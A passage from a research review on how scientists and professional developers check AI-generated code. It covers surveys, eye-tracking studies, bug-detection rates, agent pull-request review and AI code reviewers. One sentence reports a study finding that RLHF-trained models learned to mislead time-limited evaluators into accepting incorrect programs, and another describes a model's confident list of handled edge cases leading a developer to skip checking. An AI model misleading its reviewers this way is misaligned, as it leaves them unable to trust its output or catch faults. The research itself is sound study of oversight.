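These cases do not give an error rate, because O'Brien did not set out to look for missed errors and had only some of the logs. The models were also much older than today's. The cases do show how a fault can change a scientific result, or lose the data for it, without causing an error message.

How much this matters depends on the task. If a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph is a complete check. For debugging, it is less clear whether running the code is enough. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging in the later survey, the only check people mentioned was running the code. If the error message has gone, the program now gets past the point where it used to stop, but the repair may still be wrong. For example, a program that calculates an average but crashes on missing values will run if the model adds a line that drops every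 row containing one, but the average will then describe only the remaining rows.

### Faults that survived a working demonstration

Professional developers have more training in testing than most scientists. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* combines a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, with observations of 14 developers, who each spent 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their own AI tools. Five of the 14 were juniors, including a student and an intern.

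In the survey, 25.0% of developers said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it at once. To validate code, 73.3% ran it and checked the output, and 26.7% used unit tests. The share using unit tests is nearly ten times that among researchers. Part of the gap probably comes from the form of the question, because the developers ticked boxes on a list while the researchers had to think of their own checks.

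All but one of the 116 had at some time accepted generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This is very weak evidence of how well they check. If a developer accepts 500 pieces of code and each has a 1% chance of containing such a bug, the chance of accepting at least one is above 99%.

The faults themselves are more informative. Three of them survived a working demonstration:

- The two halves of an application, written in different languages, no longer agreed on the form of the data they exchanged.
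- A repair had silently switched off input validation, the part of a program that rejects unacceptable entries.
- The AI had installed software packages that were out of date.

According to the study, only people who had set aside time to read the code caught these faults. The faults did not show up in a demonstration because someone showing that a form works normally fills it in correctly, and a correct entry goes through whether or not validation is on.

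Checks other than reading could also have worked. One deliberately invalid entry would have exposed the missing validation, and a tool that lists package versions would have shown the old ones. The cases are therefore better evidence against relying on demonstrations than evidence that reading is better than a well-chosen test.

The survey results are consistent with this. People who said they read more carefully also said they had accepted buggy code less often, with a correlation of −0.53. The study warns that general conscientiousness could partly explain this. Conscientious developers may read carefully, but they may also plan requests better and test more, and any of these habits could keep bugs out. People who like to think of themselves as careful may also report both more careful reading and fewer accepted bugs. Since each person supplied both answers, the survey cannot separate these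 explanations.

Among people who had programmed for eight years or more, 21 of 41 said they read every line thoroughly, compared with 8 of 72 people with less experience. The researchers in the other survey showed no such difference, though a quarter of them had programmed for at least ten years. The surveys may differ because developers learn to read other people's code by reviewing it at work, which scientists seldom do.

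Some developers accepted code they had doubts about. One said he had already paid for it in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and would fix any bug later. Another only skimmed a change before merging it, because the model's output included a confident list of edge cases that were supposedly handled. A reminder that AI makes mistakes would not have helped either of them much, since the first already suspected a mistake and the second had a list that looked like the result of a check.

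In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched 20 people solve Python tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When Copilot was available, 16 of them left most of the programming to it. 11 of those 16 then reviewed the code manually to judge its quality and check whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

This share is higher than one might expect from the surveys, but the participants were all students, 19 of them at master's or doctoral level, and they were thinking aloud while the researchers recorded them. Saghi and colleagues did not count the faults the audits found. The four people who wrote their own code instead asked the AI for test cases that might reveal something they had overlooked.

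### How many known faults professionals find

Several experiments from 2026 come close to measuring a detection rate for professionals, but they measure something else.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to 10 minutes per file and no tests to run. The researchers planted faults in every file and labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. They also tracked the reviewers' eye movements.

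Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. But their eyes did not move over the code in smaller steps, which would have been a sign of more thorough reading. We don't know whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not score whether reviewers found the planted faults, and told them that nobody would assess their performance. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, but people may also look longer because they have already noticed something.

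About 14 of the 32 used the prompt, which appeared in the label, to judge what the code was meant to do. Reviewers of AI-written code often lack this easy aid, since the prompt may stay in someone else's chat window. Relying on the prompt does carry a risk, because the code may match a prompt that asked for the wrong thing, as happened with the students who misread the Auckland pictures.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) used real AI-generated code. They gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals up to 75 minutes to examine four security flaws. For each flaw, participants chose between two patches that both compiled and passed the relevant tests. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the patches, and let them choose again. Some switched to that patch, but most ignored the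 information.

The experiment measured preference, so a participant could choose the better of two patches and still miss a fault in it. The code did not change between the two choices, so anyone who switched because of the label was reacting to the author rather than to a fault. This gives some reason to doubt that suspicion of AI will improve checking.

Measured detection rates come from less typical tasks. O'Brien cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which programmers reviewed ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. About half of the answers contained errors, and the programmers overlooked errors in 39% of answers. Those answers came from an early version of ChatGPT and mixed code with explanations. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognised 49% of incorrect assertions, but an assertion is a single line. Detection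 rates are hard to find for professionals reading whole AI-written programs, let alone the large changes that coding agents make.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the change went into the project, and people found the other half only later. The researchers write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, but this figure follows from how they built the collection.

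Even a full count of such bugs would not give a true detection rate, because it omits the ones nobody has found. If reviewers caught 500 bugs, users reported another 500, and 500 more are still hidden, the count would suggest that reviewers caught half the bugs when they caught a third. The changes also go back to 2015, so people wrote many of them.

It is unclear how often people look at changes written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. Other agents alone reviewed 7,625 of them, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed another 4,034. A person therefore left a recorded review on about 16%, and about 61% had no recorded review. Maintainers may well read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that a person looked at is probably higher than 16%. In the terms used for students, both *c*,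 the probability of a check, and *d*, the detection rate, are uncertain here.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to spend at least as much effort on it as on code written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or more problems to discuss.

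The later history of AI-generated code is somewhat reassuring. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than changes by people. Human bug fixes also followed Claude Code's changes to a file only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. But the second comparison leaves out bugs that an agent fixed, and developers may give agents easier work. The low rates of later repair could therefore reflect careful review, good models, or faults that have yet to surface.

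### Critic models and AI reviewers

If people cannot read all the code, an AI model could help them decide where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code, partly using programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

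The same year, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after a model was trained on human approval, evaluators with limited time accepted its incorrect programs about 18 percentage points more often.

AI reviewers have since become ordinary tools. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check, so automated review has to do part of the checking. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that OpenAI uses its reviewer on all internal pull requests. About 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but she named over-reliance as a risk. Developers who like the comments may stop looking for problems the reviewer missed.

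Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the best AI reviewer on the collection that Yang and colleagues built. It identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five most important comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The researchers estimate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1%. This takes the half that people had caught and adds 64.2% of the other half:

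50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%.

The sum is right only if people still find everything they found without help, and they might not. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to other parts of the code, and they found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They also didn't save time.

People also have to act on what the AI finds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Many of the rejected suggestions may have been wrong or trivial. If some were right, projects accepted faults that the review had already found, and the simple formula for accepted faults does not include such cases.

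AI reviewers do worse on the changes where people most need help. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale. A reviewer that caught 72% of bugs in changes of one size would therefore catch about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger, other things being equal. Detection was also up to 25.5% lower in two large company projects, where more of the bugs depended on code outside the change. Some misses resembled human ones, in that the AI relied on a misleading comment or description. The agents spent most of their effort reading and searching, and seldom ran the code.

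### Skill, hidden tests and the amount of code per decision

Many of the beginners at Northeastern University could not follow a short function because they did not know the Python in it. Professional Python developers should not have this problem, but experienced people often know some of the languages they use much less well than others. Most of the scientists O'Brien interviewed worked in several programming languages, and they used AI mainly for the ones they knew least. A physicist with 20 years of experience may read code in an unfamiliar language much as a student does, although she is far better able to notice a physically impossible result.

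Familiarity with the program seems to matter at least as much as seniority. Midway through each session in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written or deliberately read the relevant code went straight to the right file, and three others could not find it. Two developers had typed hardly any of the code but were just as quick, because their teams had given the AI written instructions to follow a structure the developers already knew. Students could also find generated code easier to read if every generated program in a course had the same layout.

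Experienced programmers still tend to test only the cases that should work. Leventhal and colleagues found this habit in skilled testers long before AI-generated code, and demonstrating a program with valid input is the same habit. Confidence is also a poor guide in both groups, and professionals, like some students, may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

The hidden tests are the largest difference between the Auckland course and work outside it. Many professional projects also have automatic tests, but these mostly cover what the software already did. Tests for a new feature require a decision about what the correct results are, and increasingly the AI that wrote the feature makes that decision. Most scientists have neither kind of test. The high success rates in Auckland therefore do not carry over to work outside the course, and running only the code that looks right is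 less safe there.

The number of lines in each decision also differs greatly. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 34% of AI commits (saved sets of changes) added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human ones. Suppose faults are scattered at random through generated code, averaging one per 1,000 lines, and a reviewer reads 77 lines in 10 minutes, the time limit Khojah and colleagues set.

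| Code to accept or reject | Chance of at least one fault | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lines, a short function from an introductory course | 1% | About 1 minute |
| 77 lines, a file in the eye-tracking experiment | 7% | 10 minutes |
| 189 lines, the median change in Yang and colleagues' collection | 17% | 25 minutes |
| 1,000 lines, a large change by an agent | 63% | 2 hours 10 minutes |

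The model is equally reliable per line in every row, but the professional's large change is much more likely to contain a fault than the student's program. Reading time and the expected number of faults both grow in proportion to the number of lines, so the large change deserves as much attention per line as the small one, but it is unlikely to get it. A reviewer who stops after 10 minutes has read 8% of the 1,000 lines, and may stop sooner if the last few dozen changes were all fine. One respondent in the researchers' survey admitted to reading less as code became more complicated and "just running the code and seeing what happens".

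The Auckland students chose which programs to run, whereas a professional with a large change has to choose which parts of one program to read. None of these studies recorded both which parts professionals read and where the known faults were. They also didn't compare how often professionals run correct and faulty generated code, so we don't know whether the main Auckland finding holds for professionals.

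There is some evidence of how developers would like to choose. The developers in Bangladesh often kept login systems and database design for themselves because mistakes there have serious consequences, and set up projects by hand because a bad package is hard to detect later. They chose based on how much harm a missed fault could do, which students with equally weighted exercises had no reason to do. A developer who reads the login code closely and skims the colour scheme may accept as many faults as one who reads at random, but those faults should do less damage.
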